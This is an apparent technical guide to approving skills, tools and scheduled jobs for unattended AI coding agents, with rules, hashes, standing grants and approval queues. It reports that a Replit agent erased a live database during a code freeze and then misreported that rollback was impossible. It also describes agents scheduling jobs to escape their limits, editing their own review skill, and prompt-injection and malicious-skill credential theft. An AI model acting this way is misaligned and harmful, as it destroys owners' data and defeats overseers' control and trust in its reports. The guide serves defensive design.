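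Fourteen approvals are weaker evidence than they may seem. Even if 19% of pushes were harmful, 14 in a row would turn out well about 5% of the time (0.81^14 ≈ 0.05). Relying on them also assumes that future pushes will resemble past ones, when the owner was there to correct the agent before it pushed. Nobody does that in an unattended run.

#### Who answers for a bad result

When a developer at the keyboard approves a deletion that destroys something valuable, it is fairly clear who made the decision. If an unattended job does the same damage overnight, several people may have made part of the decision. An administrator permitted the marketplace, a colleague wrote the rule, the job's owner gave the agent an access token, and the publisher wrote the script. It seems fair to ask the rule's author whether the class the rule covers was reasonable to approve, given what anyone could have known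 then. The job's owner has to answer for relying on that rule in a job with those credentials.

That requires knowing who wrote the rule and why. Claude Code lists each rule with the settings file it comes from. If the file is under version control, its history shows who added the rule. But a rule that a developer saves from a prompt goes into a local file that normally stays out of version control, so a year later there may be no record of who added it or why. Codex has an optional field for a written justification. A team could require its members to fill in that field and to add the name of an owner and a date for the next review.

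### Name, publisher, version and hash

A rule that approves a skill has to identify it, and how it does so determines which later changes to the skill need a new decision.

| Approval by | Changes that need no new approval |
|---|---|
| Name | Any edit to the skill's files, and a different skill with the same name |
| Publisher | Any new or changed skill from that publisher, including one released by an intruder |
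| Version | Different files under the same version label, and all releases within an approved range |
| Content hash | Changes outside the folder, such as in a package or web page that the skill fetches when it runs |

Claude Code's rules for skills match them by name. The program also watches the skill folders and applies edits to sessions already running. A rule written the previous spring could therefore allow a job to load files that were created after the job started.

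If several skills share a name, Claude Code uses the organisation's copy if there is one, otherwise the user's personal copy, and otherwise the project's. A developer may therefore test a job with the personal copy on a laptop, while a server without that copy loads the project's version. Skills in plugins avoid this problem because their names include the plugin's name. Names are unreliable for programs too. GitLab's *GHSA-7ff8-xjh3-mgh6* (2026) records that OpenClaw, under a non-default setting, could run a program without a prompt if it had the same name as an approved one.

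Adding a source to the name prevents some of these mix-ups. An administrator's allowlist for the MCP servers that connect Codex to outside tools checks each server's name and either the command that starts it or its web address. The developer gt-oai explains in a change to the Codex code, which *Agent IDE* reproduces, that if the list checked only names, users could get around it by renaming a server. Someone could still replace the program stored at the approved location. gt-oai considered pinning by hash to prevent this but left it out, noting that it "would break updates".

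Approval by publisher suits a team that trusts the publisher's own reviews and wants corrections quickly. But it covers all of the publisher's skills equally, whether they format text or delete databases. In the nightly update, a rule approving everything from the library's publisher would have included the migration skill, which nobody on the team had heard of.

A version may not identify one exact set of files. The metadata fields that Anthropic lists for a skill do not include a version number, so the number usually belongs to the plugin that contains the skill. In a Codex marketplace, an entry can specify a range such as `^1.2.0`, which by the convention for JavaScript packages accepts every later release before 2.0.0. An entry can also follow a branch of a code repository, in which case the approved version is the latest commit on that branch. Codex records the version of a plugin from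 a local folder as "local", even after the files change.

A hash is a short string that a program computes from the files' contents, and any edit produces a different one. In a Codex marketplace, an entry can name the hash of one commit, which ties the plugin to the files in that commit. Correcting a spelling mistake then requires a new approval, just as adding a script does. A team with 12 skills that each change once a month would have 12 reviews a month, and might start approving new hashes without reading the changes. An approved hash also shows only that the files are the ones someone approved, not that the skill was safe.

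For an unattended job, a hash seems worth the extra work if the skill contains scripts or the job has access to credentials. For a skill that only explains the team's formatting conventions, the name and source are probably enough.

### A policy for the nightly agent

Suppose the team has reviewed a skill called `dependency-update`, which contains a script that finds and installs new versions of libraries. A short policy for the job might be:

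1. The agent may load `dependency-update` if the hash of its folder matches the one on the team's list.
2. It may run that skill's script, run the tests, commit to a new branch and open a draft pull request.
3. It may download files only from the package registries that the team already uses.
4. The software refuses any other request that needs approval. The agent continues with the next library and lists the refusals in the pull request.
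5. The developer who set up the job is responsible for this policy and reviews it every three months.

In Claude Code, the first rule needs a hook, because an allow rule checks only the name. Allow rules are enough for the second. For the third, the team should restrict network access through the sandbox, since a deny rule for a download program does not catch every way of calling it. The `dontAsk` mode handles the refusals that the fourth rule requires. The instruction to list them belongs in the job's prompt, and the agent might not follow it. The last rule applies to the team, and no setting enforces it.

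When the model tries to load the approved skill, `dependency-update`, the hook computes its hash, finds it on the list and passes the request on. No deny or ask rule matches, and an allow rule names the skill, which is what `dontAsk` mode requires, so the skill loads. Running the script is a separate request and needs its own allow rule. The hook should recompute the hash then, because the script may have changed since the skill loaded.

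A week later, the publisher releases a new version, and an automatic update puts it in the same folder before the job begins. The skill's name has not changed, so the model makes the same request. The hook finds a different hash and blocks the call before Claude Code reaches the allow rules. Without the hook, the allow rule would have matched and the agent would have loaded the new files. The drawback is that the job can do little without this skill. In the morning, a developer compares the two versions and adds the new hash to the list if the changes are acceptable.

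The unknown skill rewrites old function calls after the library's major update. The agent tries to install it from the publisher's site. No allow rule covers the installation command, so `dontAsk` blocks it, and the sandbox would block the download anyway. If a colleague had already committed the skill to the repository, the agent could try to load it directly, but the hook would block the request because the list has no entry for the skill. In either case, the library stays at its old version until a developer has read the skill's files and added their hash to the list.

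## Skill sets fixed before the run

An approved skill set is the collection of skills that a team chooses for a job, a repository or a machine before a run begins. Unlike a policy, which handles requests as the agent makes them, a fixed set is meant to avoid requests by including everything the job needs.

A team assembling a skill set can mostly find out what the job uses by watching it run a few times, whereas a team writing a policy has to imagine what an agent might ask for. For the nightly update, the skill `dependency-update` would be enough on most nights. When a library has a new major version, the agent also needs the migration skill, which isn't in the set, so the team still needs a rule for that case.

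### Skills attached to a job

Hermes's scheduler checks for due jobs once a minute. Nous Research explains that for each job, the scheduler starts a fresh session, loads any skills the owner attached, in the order listed, and adds the job's prompt as the task. Each skill loads as it would if the owner had typed its name in a chat, so the job does not depend on the model matching the task to a skill's description.

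Attaching a skill ensures that it loads but does not prevent other skills from loading. If the job's working directory is inside a repository that the owner has trusted, Hermes loads that repository's skills too. The owner can also list the groups of tools a job may use, for example web and file tools but no terminal. An agent with only those tools could still read another skill's instructions as a file, but it could not run the skill's scripts. If the job has no list, Hermes uses the owner's general list for scheduled jobs. If Hermes cannot read that general list, the run fails instead of starting with every tool.

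When someone creates or edits a job, Hermes scans its prompt for attempts to steal credentials and for prompt injection (instructions planted in text to take control of an agent). For example, it blocks a `curl` request that sends a secret in an authorisation header, whatever the destination. It scans attached skills less strictly because Hermes's own GitHub skills contain commands of this kind. A command blocked in the prompt may therefore reach the agent through a skill, which is a good reason to read the skill before attaching it.

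### Jobs that an agent creates

Owners of personal agents often let the agent create jobs. Hermes can create, edit and remove scheduled jobs through a chat. OpenAI's *Codex for almost everything* reports that Codex can also schedule future work for itself and continue a task over days or weeks.

An agent might escape its current limits by scheduling a job that has none. OpenClaw's *Automation payloads* describes a cap that prevents this. Every new job that can use tools stores an explicit tool policy. If an agent creates the job, the policy can include only the tools available to the agent in that turn, and the agent cannot widen it later. For example, a chat agent that can read files but not run commands cannot schedule a job that runs commands.

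If an authenticated operator creates a job without naming any tools, OpenClaw stores `*`, which allows all of them. An owner who sets up the nightly update by hand may therefore give it more tools than an agent could give it. Jobs that predate explicit tool policies keep their old behaviour until someone edits the policy or recreates the job.

OpenClaw is stricter about connected apps. A job that Codex creates can keep the app access of the conversation it came from, but OpenClaw checks that access against the current policy at each run. If the owner has since revoked an app or switched accounts, the job loses that access and does not fall back on other credentials.

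By default, Hermes does not let scheduled agents manage jobs. An owner can allow it with the `allow_agent_scheduling` setting. Jobs these agents create then go into the same list as the owner's, with no special ownership, so it may be hard to tell later which ones a person asked for.

Whether anyone has approved an agent-made job depends on how it came about:

- If the owner asked for the job and confirmed the agent's summary, the owner approved the task and its timing. The owner approved the skills and tools only if the summary listed them.
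- If the agent scheduled the job on its own initiative during a chat, the owner had approved some tools for a conversation that the owner could interrupt. Using the same tools every night for a year is a much larger permission.
- If a scheduled agent created the job, perhaps nobody has considered it at all. The nearest thing to an approval is the setting that someone turned on, possibly months earlier.

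A tool cap limits the damage in all three cases, but it does not show that anyone wanted the job. Hermes can create a job in a paused state, with the default reason that it awaits the operator's approval. The schedule starts only when someone resumes the job, which would give the owner a chance to check its skills and tools. But whoever creates the job has to choose this option, and Nous Research notes that an operator who can run jobs can still start a paused one by hand.

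### Skills committed to a repository

A team can keep its skills in the same repository as its code. Every agent that works there gets the same files, the commit history records who changed them, and the team can require a review before a change reaches the main branch. OpenAI does this for its Agents SDK, a library for building agents, with skills stored in `.agents/skills`. It uses a GitHub Action to run Codex when the same workflow should run automatically.

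Instructions are harder to review than code. Destefanis points out that a skill is inert text until a model reads it, so a developer cannot unit-test it like a function and has to judge it by its pass rate over several runs. A skill that goes wrong in 5% of runs still has about a 60% chance of passing ten trials in a row (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60), so a few trials may miss the problem. The team can test scripts in the skill's folder like any other code.

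Hermes loads a repository's skills only after the owner runs one command to trust the repository. Nous Research's *Skills System* explains that scheduled jobs inherit this decision. A job loads the repository's skills without a prompt if the repository is trusted, and otherwise loads none of them.

The owner decides once, but the skills can change with every `git pull`. Hermes therefore scans each project skill before listing it, and again whenever its contents change. If the scan finds hidden text or commands that send credentials elsewhere, Hermes withholds the skill. The scan would probably not catch a skill that tells the agent to delete failing tests, because such an instruction doesn't look like an attack. The team has to rely on whoever reviews the change to catch faults of that kind.

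The review also protects only the runs that use the reviewed copy. An agent that starts from the main branch gets the skills the team has merged, but one that starts from a colleague's unfinished branch gets whatever skills that colleague has committed.

### Skills that an organisation supplies

An organisation can give the same skills to every session. Codex reads skills from `/etc/codex/skills`, so administrators can build them into a machine or container. Hermes users can add a shared folder or subscribe to their organisation's GitHub repository of skills. Developers who run agents in OpenAI's hosted environments can supply skills and plugins through configuration, and save environment settings as a template for later sessions. OpenAI does not let a session's network settings go beyond those of its template.

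A shared skill folder is risky if agents can write to it. Nous Research warns that Hermes edits skills in place, including those in shared folders. If 20 people's agents use the folder, one agent's change affects the other 19 the next time they load the skill. File permissions can make the folder read-only.

A project's skill may also replace a shared skill of the same name. Hermes uses the repository's copy, whereas Claude Code uses the organisation's. In Codex, according to OpenAI, both can appear in the skill list. An organisation that wants every agent to use its own `deploy` skill should check which copy loads.

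Members may be able to choose a different environment. Anthropic lets administrators share cloud environments with the whole organisation, but these appear alongside members' personal ones. According to OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan*, eligible members can likewise create personal environments but need a separate permission, off by default, to create or edit shared ones.

### How cloud-hosted coding agents get their skills

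Codex, GitHub's Copilot cloud agent and Claude Code on the web work on a remote machine and return changes to a code repository. United Nations University's *Multi-User OpenClaw* describes a broader platform that gives each person in an organisation a separate OpenClaw workspace with three coding agents installed.

| Product | Source of skills | Preparation of the machine | Agent's network access by default | How the work comes back |
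|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex cloud | Files in the repository, though automatic selection is uncertain | Setup script with full internet access | None | Pull request and work log |
| Copilot cloud agent | Skill folders in the repository | Setup steps file, outside the firewall | Package and container registries, and hosts that Copilot needs | Pull request and session log |
| Claude Code on the web | The repository, plugins it declares, and skills enabled in the user's Claude account | Setup script, then any startup hooks | An allowlist with package registries, GitHub and cloud services | Branch or pull request with a link to the session |
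| United Nations University's platform | A community marketplace and users' own skills | Automatic set-up when a user signs in | Approved services only | Chat messages, code changes and live previews |

#### Codex

OpenAI's *Codex web* describes an agent that works in the background and can create pull requests. OpenAI's guide to Codex skills covers the command line, the code editor extension and the Codex app, but does not list the cloud. A cloud task has the repository's files, so a prompt can tell the agent to read a particular SKILL.md. A team should test whether Codex selects the skill by itself in the cloud before relying on that.

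The setup script has internet access, but the agent that runs after it has none by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, the owner can allow some or all domains and restrict requests to the GET, HEAD and OPTIONS methods, which normally retrieve information without changing anything. Data can still leak under these restrictions, because even a GET request can carry data in its address.

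#### Copilot cloud agent

GitHub's *About agent skills* lists the cloud agent among the products that support skills. According to GitHub's *About customizing Copilot cloud agent's development environment*, a team can use a file called `copilot-setup-steps.yml` to install tools and dependencies on the agent's machine beforehand.

When the firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request with the address and the command responsible. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced central controls in April that let an organisation enforce the firewall in all its repositories and stop repository administrators from adding addresses. By default, repository administrators still choose these settings.

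#### Claude Code on the web

Each session starts on a fresh virtual machine with a clone of the repository. According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, skills committed to the repository are available in the session, but those in a personal folder on the developer's laptop are not. Skills the user has enabled on claude.ai load automatically, so two colleagues who start the same task may have different skill sets. Claude Code also installs any plugins the repository declares.

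Anthropic keeps the user's real GitHub credentials outside the virtual machine. A proxy adds them to outgoing requests and allows the agent to push only to the session's current working branch. There is no comparable store for other secrets. If someone puts a key in the environment's settings, any command in the session can read it, and so can anyone else who uses that environment.

#### What happens before the agent starts

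In Codex and Copilot, the preparation step has freer internet access than the agent. If a setup script downloads the latest version of a skill from the publisher's site, the skill can change between runs even though the agent is offline. In Claude Code, the environment's network level also applies to the setup script, and installations fail if that level is "None".

An agent may even prepare the environment itself. According to Cursor's *Cloud Environment Setup*, users can have the coding agent install the dependencies, check the environment and create the first "Build", the prepared state from which later agents start. Alternatively, the team can write a Dockerfile, a text file that specifies the machine. Developers can review a Dockerfile in a pull request, but if the agent does the setup, they have to inspect the result to know what later runs will contain.

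#### Can the agent add a skill during the run?

The OpenAI, GitHub and Anthropic documentation cited here describes how skills or tools reach the machine, but it describes no way to lock the skill set once a cloud session has begun. A Claude Code agent can probably add a skill during a session, because the program watches its skill folders for changes and the default network allowlist on the web includes GitHub, where many people publish skills. Codex also detects new skills automatically in the products that support them. With the default network settings, a Codex cloud agent could write a skill but not download one.

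The agent can follow the new skill's instructions and run its script even if the program does not register the skill, as it can after a refusal. Copilot's recommended allowlist includes package registries, and a package can contain a skill's instructions and script. To keep the skill set fixed, a team has to restrict what the agent can download and run, as well as which skills it can load by name.

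Copilot and Claude Code start each new session on a fresh machine, so a skill the agent adds normally disappears unless the agent commits it to its branch. A committed skill appears in the proposed changes, where a reviewer can reject it. On United Nations University's platform, files stay in the user's workspace between sessions, so an added skill would remain.

### Do isolation and a final review make approval unnecessary?

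Cloud agents work on machines that contain few or none of the user's own files, and a person usually reviews the agents' code before merging it. Some developers conclude that nobody needs to approve the steps before that review. United Nations University calls its workspace "more permissive than a local install while being more secure in practice."

Hermes skips dangerous-command checks in containers and cloud sandboxes for a similar reason. Nous Research says "the container itself is the security boundary". Hermes's Docker containers also run with restricted privileges and at most 256 processes, and Nous Research says that using such a container "eliminates the need for dangerous command approval entirely."

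This is a good argument when the goal is to protect the host machine. If an agent deletes every file in a disposable container, the owner can start another one. The argument is much weaker for anything the agent can reach from inside the container.

#### What isolation leaves exposed

Many jobs need credentials. When Hermes loads a skill that declares the environment variables it needs, it automatically gives the container any of them that the owner has set. It can also pass in files with access tokens, which the container can read but not change. Nous Research warns that code in a container can read forwarded variables and send them elsewhere. The check on dangerous commands is off inside the container, where these credentials are available.

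In the nightly update, the team might give the container a token for its private package registry. The migration skill's script could rename the old functions correctly, then read the token and send it to its author's server. The host would be unharmed, and the team would delete the container in the morning, but the token would still work and the script's author could use it from anywhere.

Restricting the network would prevent some of these leaks. With Codex's default settings, the script could not contact an outside server once the agent had started. Claude Code's default allowlist is broader and includes `*.amazonaws.com`, which covers storage that any Amazon customer can rent, so a script could send data to an attacker's storage at an approved address. Connectors to external tools are a separate route because their traffic goes through Anthropic's servers, not the session's network.

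United Nations University describes its workspace as a disposable volume that holds nothing of value except what the user puts there. But it also invites users to add keys for 19 providers and connect their Slack and Telegram accounts. A secure container does not stop an agent with a Slack token from posting to colleagues.

Users of that platform can install more than 700 community skills from the ClawHub marketplace. United Nations University reports that 12% of ClawHub's community skills contained malicious code in early 2026. At that rate, someone who picked five skills at random would have about a 47% chance of getting at least one malicious skill (1 − 0.88^5). A careful user would do better, but choosing carefully is already a form of skill approval.

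#### What a reviewer can see

A pull request shows the changes to the code, but not which files the agent read, which messages it sent or what it did to a database. In the example above, a reviewer would see correctly renamed functions and passing tests.

OpenAI gives an example of such a leak. A developer asks Codex to fix an issue on GitHub, and the issue's text includes a command that supposedly reproduces the bug. The command sends the latest commit to an outside server. If Codex has internet access and runs the command, the data leaks before Codex proposes a fix. OpenAI therefore advises users to review the agent's work log as well as its output.

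The other products offer similar records. Copilot keeps session logs, and Anthropic adds a link to the session in pull requests and commits, so a reviewer can open the run that produced them. At five seconds per tool call, though, a reviewer would need over two hours to read the whole log of an average proof check by She and Wang's agents. The log may also show only that the agent ran a script, not everything the script did.

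Copilot's firewall warnings are useful here because they automatically show the reviewer suspicious requests. They cover only requests that the firewall blocked, so data sent to an allowed address triggers no warning. GitHub also cautions that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall.

SAIF, a company that documents its own use of Copilot, states that Copilot's automated code review reads its review skill from the branch that contains the proposed changes. If so, an agent that edits the skill on that branch can change the instructions for reviewing its own work. Teams that use this automated review should require a person to review any change to a skill file.

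#### When the argument holds

Isolation and a final review can be enough if the only valuable thing at risk is the code the agent will propose. For example, an agent working on a public repository might have no internet access, no connectors and no credentials except one that lets it push to a single branch. A bad skill could still waste the run or produce a subtle bug, but it would have few ways to cause harm before the review.

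Each added credential or connection weakens the argument. A registry token exposes private packages, a database connection exposes customer data, and a Slack connector lets the agent send messages that nobody can take back. The owner then needs to know, before the skill runs, what it does with that access.

### How a fixed set drifts

A set can change after its approval even if nobody deliberately adds a skill to a job. This drift has several causes.

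Each Hermes update installs any newly bundled skills in every profile unless the owner has opted out, so the list of installed skills may grow after an owner has reviewed it.

**Files fetched during a run.** A skill's behaviour can change with the packages and web pages it fetches, even if its folder stays the same. Setup scripts can also change how a skill behaves. Claude Code saves a snapshot of the machine after the setup script finishes and reuses it for about seven days, or until someone changes the script or the allowed hosts. If the script downloads a skill, runs use the same copy until the snapshot expires. Later runs may then get a different copy without a new decision by the team.

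By default, Hermes lets agents write and change skills freely, including during a background review that can follow a turn. A skill attached to the nightly update could therefore change because of something the owner told the agent in an unrelated chat. OpenClaw has an automatic mode that schedules an unattended review of the skill collection every seven days.

The same skill files may produce different behaviour after a change of model, because a skill's effect depends on the model that uses it. Hermes jobs use the owner's main model unless the owner fixes a model for the job or for all scheduled jobs. An owner who switches to a cheaper model for chatting may therefore also change what a nightly job does with its skills. Nous Research lets only the owner, not agents, choose a different model.

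#### Why sets grow

People usually add a skill to solve a current problem, but removing one has little visible benefit and might break a job that runs only at the end of each quarter. If nobody remembers why a skill is there, leaving it alone is safer for whoever would be blamed.

In some products, the effects of removing a skill are hard to notice. Hermes lets users group skills into bundles that load with a single command. If a skill in the bundle is missing, Hermes loads the others and notifies the agent of the missing skill, and the task continues, perhaps with a worse result.

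A larger set of skills gives reviewers more text and scripts to check and gives the model more descriptions to choose between. Codex limits its initial list of skills to about 2% of the model's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, or to 8,000 characters if the window's size is unknown. Only seven descriptions of the maximum length would fit within 8,000 characters. According to OpenAI, if the list is too long, Codex first shortens the descriptions, and for very large sets it may leave some skills out and show a warning. In an unattended run, a skill the job needs may be left out without anyone seeing the warning.

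Skills are easier to remove when they are attached to individual jobs, because the owner can first find the jobs that name a skill and test them. If every job uses one large shared folder, the owner has to find out which skills the agents used, and the logs may not go back far enough to include a job that runs only occasionally.

### Pinning or automatic updates

Pinning a skill to one version keeps it as the team reviewed it, including any faults. Automatic updates quickly deliver corrections, but also a publisher's mistakes and an intruder's changes.

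Suppose an intruder takes over a publisher's account and releases a malicious version, which the publisher withdraws two days later. A job that updates every night will probably install it, but a team that waits a week before adopting new versions will not. The same wait also leaves the team exposed for an extra week when the publisher releases an urgent security fix. A team could wait by default and make an exception for security fixes after reading the change.

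Hermes separates checking for updates from installing them. `hermes skills check` compares installed skills with the publishers' current copies and reports the differences, while `hermes skills update` installs the new versions. An unattended job can run the first command every week and leave the second to a person. Owners may not expect `update` to skip any skill that someone has edited locally. This protects the edit, but even a typo correction can stop the skill from receiving security fixes.

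Automatic updates are easier to justify when a person is watching the session, since they may notice a familiar skill behaving differently. In the nightly update, a new version would first run at 02:00 with access to the team's registry token. The team could instead keep `dependency-update` in its repository and treat a new version like any other code change. A developer would read the diff, run the new version once on a test branch without the token, and then merge it. If the next nightly run went wrong, the developer could restore the previous version from the repository's history.

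## Holding the decision until a person returns

Written rules and fixed skill sets settle requests before a run begins. When neither covers a request, the system can hold it until someone returns to decide. The run may wait for the answer or continue without that step while the request stays in a queue. Either way, the person decides after seeing the actual request, which isn't possible when writing a rule in advance. The drawback is delay, and the code, the skill or the machine may change before the answer comes.

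### A scheduled job's request in OpenClaw

When an agent in a scheduled OpenClaw job tries to run a shell command that needs approval, the run waits. OpenClaw sends an approval card to the connected screens where the owner can answer, such as the panel in its Mac app. The owner can allow the command once, always allow it, or deny it.

The owner can also list the waiting requests from the command line. According to OpenClaw's *Approvals*, the list shows the agent and session behind each request, its age and the time left before it expires. OpenClaw prints the full text of every request below the summary, so a narrow window cannot hide the end of a long command. Nobody can approve an expired request. If two people answer, the first decision stands, and the second person gets an error if they chose differently.

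In an ordinary session, if the user answers "Always allow", OpenClaw saves the command with its exact arguments and working directory. For a scheduled job, the same answer creates a standing grant, a permission that covers later runs of the same job. If the owner of a nightly job gives this answer for a script that checks software licences, the job runs the script on the following nights without a prompt.

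Each grant applies to one job and one exact command. By default it lasts until someone revokes it, but the owner can limit a single grant to, for example, 30 days or set a default duration for all grants. Another command lists each grant's job, command, number of uses and whether it is still valid. If the owner revokes a grant, the job requests approval again at its next run. Editing or deleting a job also ends its grants.

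Exact matching can make a grant too narrow to be useful. A nightly job that pushes to a branch named after the date runs a different command each time, such as `git push origin update-2026-12-05`, so the owner would have to approve it every night. The owner could move the push into a script with a fixed name, but the grant would then also cover any later changes to the script. An administrator can also schedule a command directly, without an agent, and OpenClaw does not apply its approval prompts to it because an administrator wrote it.

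Zapier, which connects business applications, uses broader grants. Its software kit can request approval when a scheduled script makes a call that the owner has not yet permitted. The owner chooses a scope for the connection, typically "Read only" or "Read + Write". Zapier notes that a read-only approval does not cover a later write, so the script has to request approval again. This produces fewer prompts than approving exact commands, but an owner who wants to permit one write may end up permitting many.

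An unanswered approval request may eventually disable a recurring job. According to the release notes for OpenClaw *v2026.8.1*, recurring jobs disable themselves after ten failed executions in a row. If each run fails because no one answers, a nightly job stops after ten nights.

### When an unattended run can still reach someone

In a separate scheduled job, OpenClaw tells the agent that no one is present to clarify or approve anything. The agent's last message must be the finished result, not a question or a plan, unless the job's own instructions call for one. The agent must also state any failure plainly. However, the same job can still send an approval card, and the owner may be close enough to answer it a minute later.

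A run can be unattended even though some of its requests reach a person. The model cannot stop to ask which of two designs the owner prefers, but the program that checks its commands can send a permission request whenever an approval screen is connected. The model then gets the command's result later than usual.

Within one OpenClaw job, a shell command may wait for the owner's approval, but if an app connected through Codex needs interactive approval, OpenClaw refuses the call and returns a message on how to fix the problem. OpenClaw also leaves connected tools out of scheduled Codex jobs if someone must be present to approve them. Claude Code's scheduled cloud tasks have no approval prompts during a run, so no approval request can reach the owner.

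A skill can also change an agent's behaviour without triggering an approval request. OpenClaw's cards cover steps such as shell commands. If a new skill only tells the agent to leave certain findings out of a report, no command needs approval, so the owner gets no card.

### Skills that wait for review

A command usually has to run now or not at all, whereas a new skill can often wait until the next day. A system can therefore stage the skill, which means storing it for review so that no agent can load it until someone accepts it. OpenClaw and Hermes both have a queue for staged skills.

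OpenClaw keeps the skills that an agent writes for itself in its Skill Workshop. At launch, each skill began as an inactive proposal in a file called PROPOSAL.md, according to OpenClaw's blog post *Skill Workshop*. According to the current manual page, also titled *Skill Workshop*, changes now apply immediately by default and the owner can undo them. The owner can still hold drafts for review by setting the learning mode to `propose`.

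#### One skill from draft to use

An owner using `propose` mode might sort the week's email with an agent. After ten steps by the model, a background run reviews the conversation and finds a sorting routine worth keeping. It saves a draft containing a complete SKILL.md and the reason for it. OpenClaw does not announce drafts, so the owner finds this one only by opening the list of drafts or typing `/learn drafts`.

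The owner then reads the instructions and applies or discards the draft. If the draft changes an existing skill, OpenClaw shows the differences from the current version. Once the owner applies the draft, OpenClaw saves any previous version and refreshes the agent's list of skills. The agent can normally use the new skill from its next turn.

Until then, the agent keeps working with the skills it has. It can still sort the next week's email, though it may have to work out the routine again. OpenClaw never loads a draft as a skill, but the agent can still read the draft's text through its tool for managing skills. An owner who suspects that a draft contains malicious instructions should therefore discard it rather than leave it in the queue.

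In `propose` mode, OpenClaw holds only the drafts from background reviews for approval. The agent can still write a skill directly when the owner asks for one. Each agent's queue holds up to 50 drafts. When it is full, the reviews save nothing new, so an owner who never checks the queue eventually stops getting suggestions.

Once a draft is applied, the learned skill is always visible to the agent it belongs to, and OpenClaw's skill allowlists do not apply to it. The owner has to archive the skill to hide it.

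A draft can also become outdated while it waits, because someone may edit the skill it would replace. OpenClaw's *Self-learning and approval settings* describes an earlier version that tied each such proposal to a hash of the existing skill. OpenClaw also changed that version to require another review if the proposal changed. In the current version, a draft replaces the whole SKILL.md, so the reviewer should check the lines it would delete for recent corrections.

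#### The queue in Hermes

Hermes has a broader queue, which is off by default. According to Nous Research, when an owner turns on `skills.write_approval`, Hermes stages every change the agent makes with its skill tool, including new skills, edits, deletions and supporting files. This applies to changes from both chats and background reviews. The agent keeps using the existing version in the meantime.

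Staged changes survive a restart. The owner can list them with a one-line summary of each, read the full diffs, and approve or reject them one at a time or all at once. Hermes shortens the diffs in chat apps, so an owner who approves a long change from a chat may not have seen all of it. A skill with scripts is better reviewed at a computer.

#### Whose skills each queue covers

Neither queue covers installing a third-party skill. OpenClaw's drafts contain only skills an agent proposes, and owners manage skills from ClawHub or plugins separately. Hermes scans a third-party skill and asks for confirmation when someone installs it. Its queue does cover later changes the agent makes to that skill.

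The migration skill in the nightly update comes from the library's publisher, so it would not enter either queue. The team could use pull requests instead. The agent would note the skill's address and version in its morning pull request, and a developer who wants the skill would open a second pull request that adds the skill's folder to the repository. The skill would then wait for the team's normal code review, where colleagues can read its script before any agent loads it.

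### What a late approval has to establish

In July 2025, a coding agent on the development platform Replit erased a live database during a declared code freeze. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. *Authorization you build*, a UT Austin lecture, explains that the freeze existed only as an instruction to the model and that no person saw the exact change to the database before it ran.

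In the lecture's remedy, the agent first prepares a complete description of the action without carrying it out. For publishing a make-up quiz, the description names the course, the quiz, the student, and the opening and closing times. It also includes a hash of the questions and requires that the student has made no attempt and the quiz is unpublished. A person approves a hash of this description. If anyone then changes the student or the closing time, the hash no longer matches and the program rejects the approval.

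The approval records who gave it, when they did and when it expires. It also contains a random value that the program accepts only once, so nobody can use the same approval twice. Just before acting, the program checks all of this and tests the conditions again. If something has changed, it stops and prepares a new description for a new decision.

Afterwards, the program stores a receipt with the approval and the observed result, because the agent's own report is not enough. For example, the Replit agent claimed that a rollback was impossible, but restoring the data worked.

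In the lecture's example, an approval lasts 15 minutes. That limit starts when the person approves, so it does not restrict how long the request may wait beforehand. A request from 02:00 could still be open at 09:00, and an approval given then would expire at 09:15. A system also needs a limit on how long requests stay open, because an old request may describe a situation that no longer exists. It still needs the limit on approvals, because an old approval may release an action that the approver has forgotten about.

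If a request expires with no answer, the action does not go ahead. The lecture's rule is "Never convert 'operator unavailable' into implied permission."

#### Knowing who approved

A record of who approved a request is reliable only if the system identifies people reliably. *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a Cloudflare guide for developers building agents on its platform, includes sample code for a table that stores each decision with the person's name, the time and a reason. But the Approve button in the sample interface always sends the name "admin", so a team that copied the code unchanged would record the same approver for every request. The UT Austin version takes the name from the user's login.

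An agent that can control the mouse might press the approval button itself. OpenClaw reduces this risk on Macs by keeping its approval panels out of the screenshots that one of its tools takes. It also refuses native computer input while a request is open. These protections do not cover browser automation or other companies' automation software on the same machine.

### Testing standing grants against these requirements

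OpenClaw's two ways of allowing a command compare with the lecture's requirements as follows.

| Requirement | "Allow once" | Standing grant |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action | The command, with its arguments, directory and session | The exact command, in one job |
| Known approver | Only users with approval rights can answer | The same, but the list of grants does not include the approver |
| Expiry | One use, and the request expires if nobody answers | None by default, or a chosen number of days |
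| Unchanged situation | A changed command fails, and so does a changed script if OpenClaw could identify the file | Ends if someone edits or deletes the job |

Allowing a command once meets most of the requirements. OpenClaw's *safer than yolo auto mode for exec approvals* describes how an approval is bound to a command on a connected machine. If the agent changes the command after asking, OpenClaw rejects it. When the command runs one identifiable local script, OpenClaw also tries to detect changes to that file between the approval and the run, a check it describes as best-effort. It refuses to create the approval if it cannot identify exactly one file.

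A standing grant is meant for repeated use, so it fails the single-use requirement. More seriously, circumstances can change while the job and the command stay the same. An owner might read a script and always allow the command that runs it, and an update might replace the script three weeks later. OpenClaw says its file check covers the time between approval and execution, so an owner should test whether it also protects later runs under a grant. Even an unchanged script could do more damage if the job has since received a more powerful access token.

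Editing the job causes the opposite problem. If the owner fixes a typo in the prompt on Tuesday afternoon, every grant for the job ends, even though its commands have not changed. That night, the run stops at the first command that needs a grant. After an edit, the owner can avoid this by running the job once by hand and answering the approval prompts.

A standing grant approves every use after the first in advance. The owner has at least seen the command in a real run, which someone who writes a rule may not have done, but one run is weak evidence of what the same command will do in three months. An expiry date makes the owner reconsider the grant. With a 30-day limit, a nightly job uses the grant about 30 times before the owner has to approve it again.

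OpenClaw grants much shorter permissions when an administrator asks an agent in a chat to change a job. According to OpenClaw's *Manage automations*, each operation then uses a permission that works once, expires after 60 seconds and is valid only for that run. The short limit causes no problem because the administrator is present. A grant for a nightly job has to last longer, but it can still expire.

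UT Austin sorts actions by their consequences and by whether someone can reverse them. Opening a draft pull request requires only a notification, sending an email or deploying software requires exact approval, and deleting data requires two people or an emergency procedure. By this scale, a standing grant is a reasonable basis for a command that prepares a draft pull request, a poor one for a deployment, and a worse one for deleting old records.

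### Asked at 02:00, answered at 09:00

In the nightly update, the agent needs the publisher's skill at about 02:00, but the developer doesn't see the request until 09:00. Copilot's cloud sessions and OpenClaw's separate agent jobs normally end within an hour, so if waiting counts towards that limit, the run would stop at about 03:00. To wait seven hours, a job needs a longer limit or a way to save its state and stop.

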